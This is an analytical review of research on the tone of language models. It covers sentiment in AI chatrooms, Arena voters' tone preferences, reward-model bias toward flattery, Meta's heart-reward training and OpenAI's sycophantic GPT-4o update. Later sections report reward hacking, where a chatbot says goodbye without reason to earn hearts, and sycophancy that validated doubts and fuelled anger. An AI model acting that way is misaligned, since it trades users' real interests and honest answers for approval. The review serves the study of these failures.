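Together, the two measures suggest that the models' tone was mildly and steadily pleasant rather than gushing. Bian and colleagues describe the conversations as "polite but emotionally flat", which fits the results better than "cheerful". However, they did not measure politeness directly, and a count of negations cannot distinguish tact from agreement.

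### Larger groups or longer chats

Bian and colleagues extended the groups to as many as 32 characters for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Average sentiment rose steadily as groups grew beyond five characters. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which each character replies to messages that are already pleasant and makes the conversation more pleasant. This is plausible, since Blevins found that GPT models pick up the vocabulary of the message they are answering.

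However, the larger groups also had longer conversations. The limit was 30 messages for groups of up to five and 50 for groups of eight, and it rose in steps to 150 for groups of 32. The chats started getting longer and more positive at the same group size. A long chat may drift towards agreement and farewells however many characters take part. Bian and colleagues report a related drift within single chats, where messages grew more alike over the first 30 turns. Giving two characters 150 messages, or 32 characters only 30, would separate the effect of group size from that of length.

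Both human datasets consist of conversations between two people, so the study can't show whether people would also become more positive as their group grew.

### Strangers making small talk

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the conversations in both datasets. For PersonaChat, each worker received a character profile of about five sentences and chatted with a stranger as that character. For TopicalChat, pairs of workers read Wikipedia passages, fun facts and newspaper articles and then discussed them for at least 20 turns. They also had to label the sentiment of each turn, which may have made them more conscious of their tone.

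These people were strangers making small talk, whereas an assistant answers questions such as how to treat a burn or whether a business plan is sound. The answers of a pharmacist, a librarian or a help-desk worker would be a better reference level for an assistant, and they might be warmer than small talk or more businesslike. The models weren't acting as assistants either, because they were playing characters, as in Zhao and Hawkins's study.

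The topics also differed. The models debated questions such as surveillance, while the PersonaChat workers mostly talked about themselves. Debates probably invite more criticism than small talk, so matching the topics could have widened the gap, though matching message length might have narrowed it.

Bian and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers' chats do not represent more complex real conversations, but argue that the clear gap between models and these workers makes their main findings robust. But a clear gap with one group of people is weak evidence about the gap with another, as the results for o3 show.

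### Smaller gaps in other comparisons

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, also used VADER, but found that two of their three models scored close to people. Their human texts were interviews with 272 speakers of African-American Vernacular English and tweets from 2013 that were likely to be in the dialect. The models wrote imitations of both. The average score per sentence was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Google's Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o mini. The paper calls this last model GPT-4o in its results but GPT-4o mini in its methods.

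The gap is only 0.011 for Gemma and 0.025 for Llama, compared with 0.125 for GPT-4o mini. The length problem is also smaller here because Dunlap and McCoy scored sentences instead of whole messages. But topic may have hidden some of the models' positivity. When asked for an African-American speaker's life story, the models often used stereotypes of hardship, as when Llama described a neighborhood with "Lots of poverty, gangs, crime." Such words lower the score whatever the narrator's attitude, so a model that told an unusually grim story in an unusually upbeat tone could still score close to the human average.

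Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, found a clearer difference. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 3, answered questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh while playing personas such as a Hindu or a supporter of a particular party, and people who had those identities answered the same questions. The models' answers averaged 5.99 on the nine-point scale of the word list from Dodds's research group, and the people's answers averaged 5.60.

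This comparison has an advantage over the chatroom study because people and models answered the same questions. But their answers differed in stance as well as tone. When asked who deserved credit for Bangladesh's declaration of independence, a human supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival party of distorting history. GPT-5, playing a supporter of the same party, credited the "collective effort of millions of Bengalis". The accusation contains more unhappy words, but it also takes a position that GPT-5 avoided. Overall, models used words like "violence", "corruption" and "criticism" less often than people did.

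The models used "freedom", "harmony" and "liberation" more often than people did. Several questions were about the 1971 war, which Bangladeshis call the Liberation War. A model that wrote out the war's name more often than people did would have received a higher happiness score as a result.

Prama and colleagues also left out all words rated between 4 and 6, which makes differences larger. Suppose a text has nine words rated 5 and one rated 8. Its average is 5.3 with all the words and 8 without the neutral ones. The gap of 0.39 is therefore between the average ratings of only the emotional words in the two sets of answers.

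People scored above the neutral point in both studies, at 0.135 on a scale centered on 0 and at 5.60 on a scale centered on 5, as expected from the positivity bias that Dodds and colleagues found in human vocabulary. In the Bangladesh study, the models scored 0.99 above the midpoint and people scored 0.60 above it, so more than half of the models' skew also appears in the human answers. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models could inherit the positivity bias of human language, even though bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones. That could explain why models score above the midpoint, but it explains less well why they score above people who answer the same questions, unless the training text is more positive than those people's writing.

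### Why the results disagree

The finding in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey that model text is more neutral rests on only three papers from 2023, one of which studied tweets and another answers to questions. In any case, it does not necessarily contradict a higher average for models. Consider invented shares of labels from a three-class scorer, where a positive text counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1:

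| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Model | 30% | 65% | 5% | +0.25 |

The model is neutral more often than people are and positive less often, but its average score is more positive because it is so rarely negative. Studies of the same texts could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they count neutral labels or average the scores.

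This cannot explain every difference between the studies. GPT-4o mini wrote more positive sentences than people did and fewer neutral ones, as did the other two models in the dialect study to a lesser degree. Those studies also vary in what the models wrote and whom they compared them with:

| Study | Models' task | Human reference | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | group chats in character | paid strangers chatting in pairs | VADER, per message | models usually more positive |
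| Dunlap and McCoy | interviews and tweets in dialect | interviews and tweets by people | VADER, per sentence | two models close to people, one clearly higher |
| Prama and colleagues | answers in character on divisive topics | people with the same identities | Dodds's word list | models more positive |
| Terčon and Dobrovoljc | many genres | mostly human texts of the same genres | various | often more neutral, no agreement on direction |

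Genre probably explains much of the difference, since a group chat invites friendly remarks. Divisive political questions give people a reason to be harsh, and models seem less likely to respond harshly. Genre may also explain the conflicting findings on hedging. One study in the survey found fewer expressions of uncertainty in model text than in human text, the opposite of the cautious feedback that Zhao and Hawkins observed.

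Tone also differs between models. Another study in the survey found that negative emotion in news articles generated by Llama models increased with model size, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One figure for how much more positive "AI" is than people could not cover all of these cases.

### Rewriting a fixed text

Giving a model a human text to rewrite removes many of these differences, because the original supplies the topic, the stance and a baseline for comparison. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts, including student essays and very short arguments in English and German. They discarded two models whose output was barely legible and analyzed the other four: two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

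All four models made the English texts slightly less positive. For Llama 3.1, average sentiment fell from 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huber and Niklaus found no positivity bias and concluded that the model tended to make texts more neutral.

They also classified how each text had changed, using

percentage shift = 100 × (new score − old score) / |old score|

A shift below −20% counted as negative and one above +20% as positive. By this measure, 46% of the texts became more negative, 27% became more positive and 26% stayed about the same. (The paper gives the first group as 335 texts, but the percentages and the other two counts imply 355.)

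Percentages exaggerate these changes because the original scores are low. A 20% shift from 0.11, a typical score for the student texts, is only 0.022. The percentage can be enormous when the original score is near zero. For example, a change from 0.001 to 0.05 is a shift of 4,900%. This is why the average shift was +629% even though the median was −15% and the average score fell by 0.018. That fall is more informative than the percentages, and it is very small.

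The German texts became much more positive, unlike the English ones, but Huber and Niklaus scored the German texts with a different instrument, which gives separate probabilities for negative, neutral and positive. Either the models edit German differently or the instrument scores edited text differently, and the study's results don't show which.

Llama 3.1 also copied stylistic peculiarities of the originals. In two studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, programs that detect AI writing performed worse on text that a model had rephrased from a human original, which also suggests that models keep some of the original's style. A model working from a human text may have less opportunity to use its own default tone. In an essay, it also has no user to greet, thank or reassure. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't make every text they work on more cheerful, but weak evidence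 about how they address people.

Two reviewers who did not know which version was which preferred the rewritten texts 79% of the time. They agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that people can prefer a model's version even when it is not more positive.

### Ratings and positive replies

Bian and colleagues suspect that models become positive because people reward pleasant replies during RLHF. To look for this preference, they scored the sentiment of replies in two datasets that developers use for training. PRISM contains people's ratings of model replies from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback contains ratings from 0 to 10. They counted replies rated above the midpoint as preferred and those below it as dispreferred. Preferred replies were more positive on average in both datasets (p < 0.001), and the gap was larger in PRISM.

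The UltraFeedback ratings came from an AI model, so they are not direct evidence of what people like. The word "preferred" is also misleading, because it covers any reply that scored above 50 in PRISM or above 5 in UltraFeedback, whether or not it beat an alternative. That includes 71% of the PRISM replies and 76% of the UltraFeedback ones.

The most serious problem is that the analysis pools replies to different prompts. In this invented example, raters like the less positive reply better on both topics:

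| Prompt | Reply | Sentiment | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a birthday party | A | 0.9 | 70 |
| Planning a birthday party | B | 0.8 | 80 |
| Explaining a war | C | −0.5 | 35 |
| Explaining a war | D | −0.6 | 45 |

Only the party replies are above the midpoint, so the "preferred" replies average 0.85 and the "dispreferred" ones −0.55. The difference comes entirely from the topics. If raters give lower scores to replies on grim subjects, PRISM could show the same pattern even if none of them prefers a positive tone.

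Bian and colleagues call the link between training and positivity correlational rather than causal. They did not train a model on either dataset or compare a model before and after RLHF, and they did not show that the eight models in the chatrooms learned from these ratings. A stronger test would use replies to the same prompt that differ in tone but not in content, as some experiments with voters and reward models do.

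## Which tone voters and reward models prefer

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Both replies answer the same prompt, so a dislike of grim subjects can't be mistaken for a preference for cheerful replies, as it can in the pooled ratings that Bian and colleagues used. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, reported that cheerful replies win more often. Most of that advantage seems to disappear when the analysis controls for which model wrote the reply and how accurate it was. People also showed no clear preference for flattery in an experiment that rewrote replies to add it, although language models acting as judges often choose it.

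### How Arena labelled tone

Chen and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify each model's side of a conversation as "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or encouraging), "positive" (friendly and supportive), "neutral" (calm and factual), "negative" (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) or "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). The researchers told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject was. A kind reply about a bereavement could therefore count as positive, which would rarely happen if replies were scored with a word list.

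The labels are still an imperfect measure of tone. A reply that politely points out a mistake is mildly critical, so some negative labels may reflect a reply's stance rather than its tone. The labels also have no category for hedging, and Chen and colleagues don't report checking them against human readers' judgments.

Each cell below shows how often a reply with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top:

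| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these are raw win rates, so if the models with the best answers also write cheerfully, cheerful replies will win more often even if no voter cares about tone.

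### Separating tone from the strength of the model

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β is a model's strength. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

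Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two replies in one feature, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of both replies. A 20-token gap therefore counts for more between short replies, giving 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60) but only 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020).

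Chen and colleagues added the number of emoji and the five tones to the regression. The regression can separate the effect of tone from the model's strength because a model's tone varies from one reply to the next. If one model were always very positive and no other model ever was, nobody could tell from the votes whether people liked the model or its tone.

These are the main coefficients, first from a version with only tone and emoji (the "ablation") and then from the full version:

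| Feature | Tone and emoji only | With length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.042 | +0.029 |
| Positive | +0.026 | +0.015 |
| Neutral | −0.046 | −0.026 |
| Negative | −0.052 | −0.043 |
| Very negative | +0.001 | −0.003 |
| Emoji count | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| Length | – | +0.238 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when the difference between the replies in that feature grows by one standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.042 raises the odds by about 4% (e^0.042 = 1.043), while the coefficient for length raises them by 27%. Every reply has exactly one tone, so the tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to one another. The coefficient of −0.046 for neutral means that neutral replies win less often than warmer ones from equally strong models.

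The coefficients seem to imply a much smaller advantage than 64%. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they turned the labels into numbers, but suppose that a label counts as +1 if only reply A has it, −1 if only reply B has it, and 0 otherwise. If the replies differ on a label in a quarter of votes, the standard deviation is about 0.5. A very positive reply is then two standard deviations ahead of a neutral one on "very positive" and two behind on "neutral". With equally strong models and no emoji, its chance of winning is

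σ(2 × 0.042 + 2 × 0.046) = σ(0.176) = 54%

The figure would be higher if the labels were rarer, but it would reach 64% only if the replies differed on each of the two labels in under 3% of votes. Much of the raw advantage therefore probably comes from the strength of the models that write cheerfully rather than from the cheerfulness.

### Why the rankings moved

When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emoji together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. To see how such an adjustment can change a ranking, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. That is a 70-point lead on the usual leaderboard scale, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning. If A's replies are usually longer and warmer than B's, and those differences add 43 points, A's adjusted lead is 27 points. Model C writes as plainly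 as B but is 40 points stronger, so it moves from 30 points behind A to 13 points ahead.

Expressive models tend to differ from others in more than tone, so a fall in the ranking can't be attributed to tone alone. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the experimental Llama with the version Meta released publicly. The experimental version was more enthusiastic, wrote longer replies and used more bold and italic text, each in at least 95% of pairs.

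The adjusted score is not a pure measure of skill either. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) ran a similar regression on about 137,000 votes from a French government arena. Comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the raw one. The coefficients also depended heavily on what else was in the regression. A one-standard-deviation increase in emoji use was associated with 8.8% higher odds of winning when they included no other feature, but only 3.3% higher odds when they also included formatting, length and language.

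### Insults on request and other hidden causes

Very negative replies are an exception, since they beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that users sometimes ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the model that goes along with the joke. If so, these voters are judging how well a model followed an instruction about tone. The judge ignored the user's messages, so its labels don't distinguish requested sarcasm from unprovoked sarcasm.

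The same problem could affect the results for warmth. Someone who asks for a birthday message will probably vote against a flat one, and Chen and colleagues note that neutral replies may seem disengaged in creative tasks. They don't report separate results for prompts that don't request a particular tone, so their results don't show whether voters want warmth in answers to ordinary questions.

The study is also observational, because nobody assigned tones to replies at random. A model that has solved a problem can present the solution cheerfully, while one that has failed may apologise or refuse. A voter who only wants the solution will then appear to prefer cheerfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positivity and quality may go together.

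Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, addressed this by including accuracy. They used 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, and an LLM judge scored every reply for accuracy from 0 to 10. Their tone features are simple yes-or-no labels, so each coefficient converts directly into a chance of beating an otherwise identical reply:

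| Difference between the replies | Log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | +0.04 | 51% |
| Negative tone | +0.01 | 50% |
| Tentative hedging | −0.10 | 48% |
| Emoji | +0.10 | 52% |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.39 | 60% |
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | +1.01 | 73% |

The standard error for positive tone is 0.02, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. It is only an approximate check on Chen and colleagues' result, because a different judge labelled the replies and "positive" covers more than the most enthusiastic ones. Adjusting for length may also remove part of the effect of warmth, since a friendly opening makes a reply longer. Still, an advantage of one percentage point is much smaller than the raw figures.

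Users can have strong, opposing tastes even when their average preference is near zero. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji, even though the average user slightly likes them. The estimate for positive tone is too imprecise to tell whether users differ as much over it.

Arena voters slightly disfavour tentative wording, and Findeis and colleagues found that they also tend to vote against replies that are avoidant or admit more uncertainty. These votes are therefore an unlikely cause of any excessive hedging by models, such as the over-cautious feedback that Zhao and Hawkins observed. Preferences vary between groups of voters, however. PRISM participants, whose conversations concerned controversial topics, preferred more polite and less casual replies than Arena voters did.

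### Rewriting replies to add one feature

Researchers can avoid many hidden causes by creating the difference between the replies themselves. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which they define as excessive agreement with the user. The sycophancy test had four steps:

1. GPT-4o answered a question that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"
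2. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language, without going over the top.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the flattering version to take that language out again.
4. People and models chose between the flattering version and the plain one from step 3.

Step 3 is needed because any rewriting can polish an answer or introduce mistakes. Comparing the flattering version with the original would mix those effects with the effect of flattery, so step 4 compares two rewrites. The method, called RATE, still can't guarantee that only one feature changes. For example, an answer rewritten to validate an opinion about modern art may well disagree with that opinion less, which changes the answer's stance.

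Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the replies answered specialist research questions.

### Skew rate and miscalibration

A reward model gives each reply a score, s. The Bradley–Terry formula applies here too, with the scores of replies in place of the strengths of models:

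P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

A formula converts a reward model's scores for two replies into the probability that a person would choose the first over the second. Scores of 2.3 and 1.3 give a probability of 73%. Developers train the reward model so that this formula gives high probabilities to the replies people chose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues look only at which reply in each pair scores higher, and they calculate two rates:

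skew rate = share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently

In an invented test of ten pairs, the choices might be as follows:

| | People choose flattering | People choose plain |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses flattering | 3 | 2 |
| Model chooses plain | 2 | 3 |

The model and people each choose the flattering version in five pairs out of ten, so both have a skew rate of 50%. But they disagree on four pairs, so miscalibration is 40%. A model can therefore choose flattering replies as often as people do and still be poor at predicting which ones people will choose.

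The results for flattery are similar. Four open reward models, built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, with miscalibration of 40.6%. The LLM judges GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed much more from people, choosing the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. GPT-4o also wrote all the replies, so its choices may partly reflect a bias towards its own phrasing.

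The figure of 50% for people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, because it comes from only 100 pairs. The raters also agreed about as much as they would have by choosing at random. If a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, their agreement averaged 74.1% on the 85 pairs that produced a majority, while random choices would average 75%. The raters may not have cared much about flattery, or may have chosen for unrelated reasons. Even a perfect reward model could not have predicted such choices reliably, so some of the miscalibration was unavoidable.

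Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlate how much more of a feature one reply has with which reply wins. The mean correlation over the five features is +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. These averages are weak evidence about flattery, because reward models and people differed more on other features than on flattery. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

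The results of training the reward models to reject the added features support this distinction. Miscalibration fell by more than 22 points on vagueness but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The rise is small enough that it could be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute it to overcorrection, since even before this training the models chose flattery less often than people did.

### Warmth, flattery and vagueness

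The results for voters and raters are easier to reconcile if warmth, flattery and vagueness are treated separately. A warm reply can still contradict the user, as the hangover reply might, while a flattering one gives up accuracy to please. A vague answer to the hangover question might be "Coffee affects energy, mood, hydration and well-being, all of which matter after a night out." This confidently makes several broad claims without answering the question, and it is neither warm nor hedged. A hedged reply can be much more specific, as in "Water may ease the headache within an hour." So although the reward models chose vague replies in about 61% of pairs, this is not evidence that they reward caution or politeness.

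Arena's judge could label both warm and flattering replies positive, so a voter who likes warmth but dislikes flattery would still add to the apparent preference for positive tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested replies that validate an opinion, so their results don't show how people react to friendliness alone.

The numbers are also compatible. After adjusting for model strength, the Arena votes suggest an advantage for warmth of only a few percentage points, which a test with 100 pairs could easily miss.

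Arena voters also judge answers to their own prompts, while the paid raters judged answers to opinions that a researcher had supplied. Praise may sway the person being praised more than a bystander. The raters also had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them more critical. But a pleasant tone may also sway bystanders, since Zhao and Hawkins suspected that their evaluators picked whichever feedback sounded nicer. A better test would be to make replies friendlier without changing their stance, then have the people who wrote the prompts choose between the original and friendlier versions.

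### Tone in newer studies of reward models

Studies from 2026 also find that tone has a modest role. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that joy was the most common emotion in both the chosen and the rejected replies in the human preference data it examined. The chosen replies contained slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the known biases of reward models. This is close to a preference for cheerfulness, though exclamation marks are a narrow measure of it.

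Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and another collection of human preferences. They tested which of 84 features, including emotion, politeness and sycophancy, predicted how well the reward models matched people's choices. Length, compliance with the request and which model wrote the reply were among the strongest predictors, while sycophancy contributed little overall.

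One exception was accepting the user's framing without question. When only the reply that people chose did this, the reward models were much worse at predicting the choice on pairs that were not in their training data. This fits the finding that reward models can favour agreement with the user less than people do. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations, not causes. A reward model may also favour a tone indirectly, because it favours the replies of a chatbot that typically uses that tone.

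### From preferences to a model's tone

Neither the Arena analysis nor the rewriting experiment shows that these preferences changed the tone of any deployed model. Chen and colleagues analysed votes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested and retrained reward models, but neither group trained an assistant on the preferences or compared a product before and after such training.

If voters' preferences were steadily making models warmer, each new release might be warmer than the last. Findeis and colleagues sent 500 Arena prompts to ten models and had two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, compare each reply with GPT-4o's. The scores below are the share of prompts on which the newer model showed more of a trait, minus the share on which GPT-4o did. The Gemini judge's score comes first in each cell.

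| Model | Compliments the prompt | Enthusiastic | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.47 / −0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.03 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.13 | −0.18 / −0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.27 | −0.07 / −0.34 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.11 / 0.38 | 0.18 / −0.15 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.10 / −0.13 | −0.14 / −0.20 | −0.28 / −0.51 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.05 / 0.17 | −0.23 / −0.57 |
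| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.06 / 0.20 | −0.15 / −0.36 |

Compliments fell sharply between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, so they are not rising steadily with newer models. These drops don't rule out some influence from voters, since developers may be deliberately counteracting it.

The scores for politeness are much less reliable than those for compliments. The judges even disagree on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is more polite than GPT-4o. People also find politeness hard to judge. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed on whether the replies in a pair differed in politeness barely more often than chance would predict.

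Researchers can test directly whether preferences shape behaviour by changing the reward and training a model on it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from 89 separately scored behaviours, with weights estimated from the preferences of language models. The estimated weights encouraged sycophancy. When the researchers penalised it instead, the trained models' answers depended much less on the user's stated opinion, even on topics the training had not covered. To detect sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt and checked whether the substance of the answer changed. The result therefore shows that a reward can change a model's stance, but leaves open whether it would change warmth in the same way.

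## Changing tone through training and product releases

Training a chatbot on users' approval can make it more cheerful. The clearest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies likely to receive a heart from users. A stronger reward led to more hearts and a more cheerful tone, though the paper doesn't report how much more cheerful. OpenAI used a similar reward in an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, but it changed several other things at the same time. Written instructions can also make a model warmer, sometimes by about as much as training does.

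### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because they were associated with continued use. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds.

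Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies from real conversations to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so they raised the share of those replies to a tenth of the training data. The model scores a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The replies it scores highest are often emotional and often include a goodbye. The model is poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they expected it to be useful only for improving tone or style.

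The chatbot started as Llama 3 70B, already trained to follow instructions. For each prompt it wrote four replies, and the training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, but their weight on the heart score was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
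|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Change in reply length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The numbers of hearts come from a live test in which Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Each version received at least a million prompts.

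### What random assignment rules out

Chance decided who used which version, so happy users, sad users and tax questions should have been spread almost evenly over the three groups. Without random assignment, a chatbot might receive more hearts because its users were happier or asked for more birthday messages. With it, the user-tone and topic effects in the additive model are the same on average in every group, so the difference in hearts must come from the chatbots. A user may become friendlier after a few cheerful replies and then get even more cheerful ones, but this counts as part of the chatbot's effect because the chatbot started it.

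The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the larger increase and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one, 9.7%. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, although Han and colleagues assigned users, not prompts, to the versions. One enthusiastic user may give dozens of hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider, and the 9.7% increase could be due to chance.

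Hearts are also an indirect measure of tone. To measure tone itself, Han and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on replies outside the live test and read some of the replies themselves. After training on hearts, the classifier rated replies as more positive, and they saw more cheerful wording and more exclamation marks. Reply length hardly changed, so it cannot explain either result. But neither the paper nor its appendix gives the classifier's scores, so the tone change could be large or barely noticeable.

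The published examples don't show the typical size of the effect, because Han and colleagues picked pairs with large differences in heart score. In one pair, the user has expressed gratitude. The baseline reply wishes them "a wonderful rest of your day", while the higher-scoring reply wishes them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". The prompt isn't neutral, and even the baseline reply is warm. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the experiment provides little evidence about the tone of answers to plain factual questions.

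Han and colleagues suggest that the cheerful tone helped earn the extra hearts. This is plausible, since Arena voters modestly prefer a positive tone, but random assignment doesn't test it. Random assignment shows that the training as a whole caused the increase, and the training changed more than tone.

### Early goodbyes and lower helpfulness

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

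This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, so the chatbot began saying goodbye whether or not the user was leaving.

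The word "bye" can account for only a small part of the 28% increase. If including "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of messages that contain it from 0.72% to 2.8% would add about 2% to the total number of hearts. Farewells that don't use the word, such as "Have a wonderful day!", may have added more.

Helpfulness fell by about 16% in the aggressive version, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the reward score's zero point is arbitrary. The difference between scores is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which the helpfulness model uses, a gap of 0.25 means that people would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. These losses are modest, and cheerful wording may not have caused them, since, as Han and colleagues point out, effort put into raising one reward leaves less for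 the others.

Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions. The reward model tended to penalise justified refusals, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal. A sentiment score would not reveal this change in what the chatbot will do.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone many times, and these changes form a kind of natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher arranged. The best-known change reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

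A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Fuelling anger is not cheerful, so the problem was mainly sycophancy. A sentiment classifier might have scored some of the worst replies as negative.

According to the same account, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs ratings had probably added to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

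The results from Meta's three chatbots, which isolate the effect of a single reward, make this explanation more believable because hearts and thumbs are similar signals. But the GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

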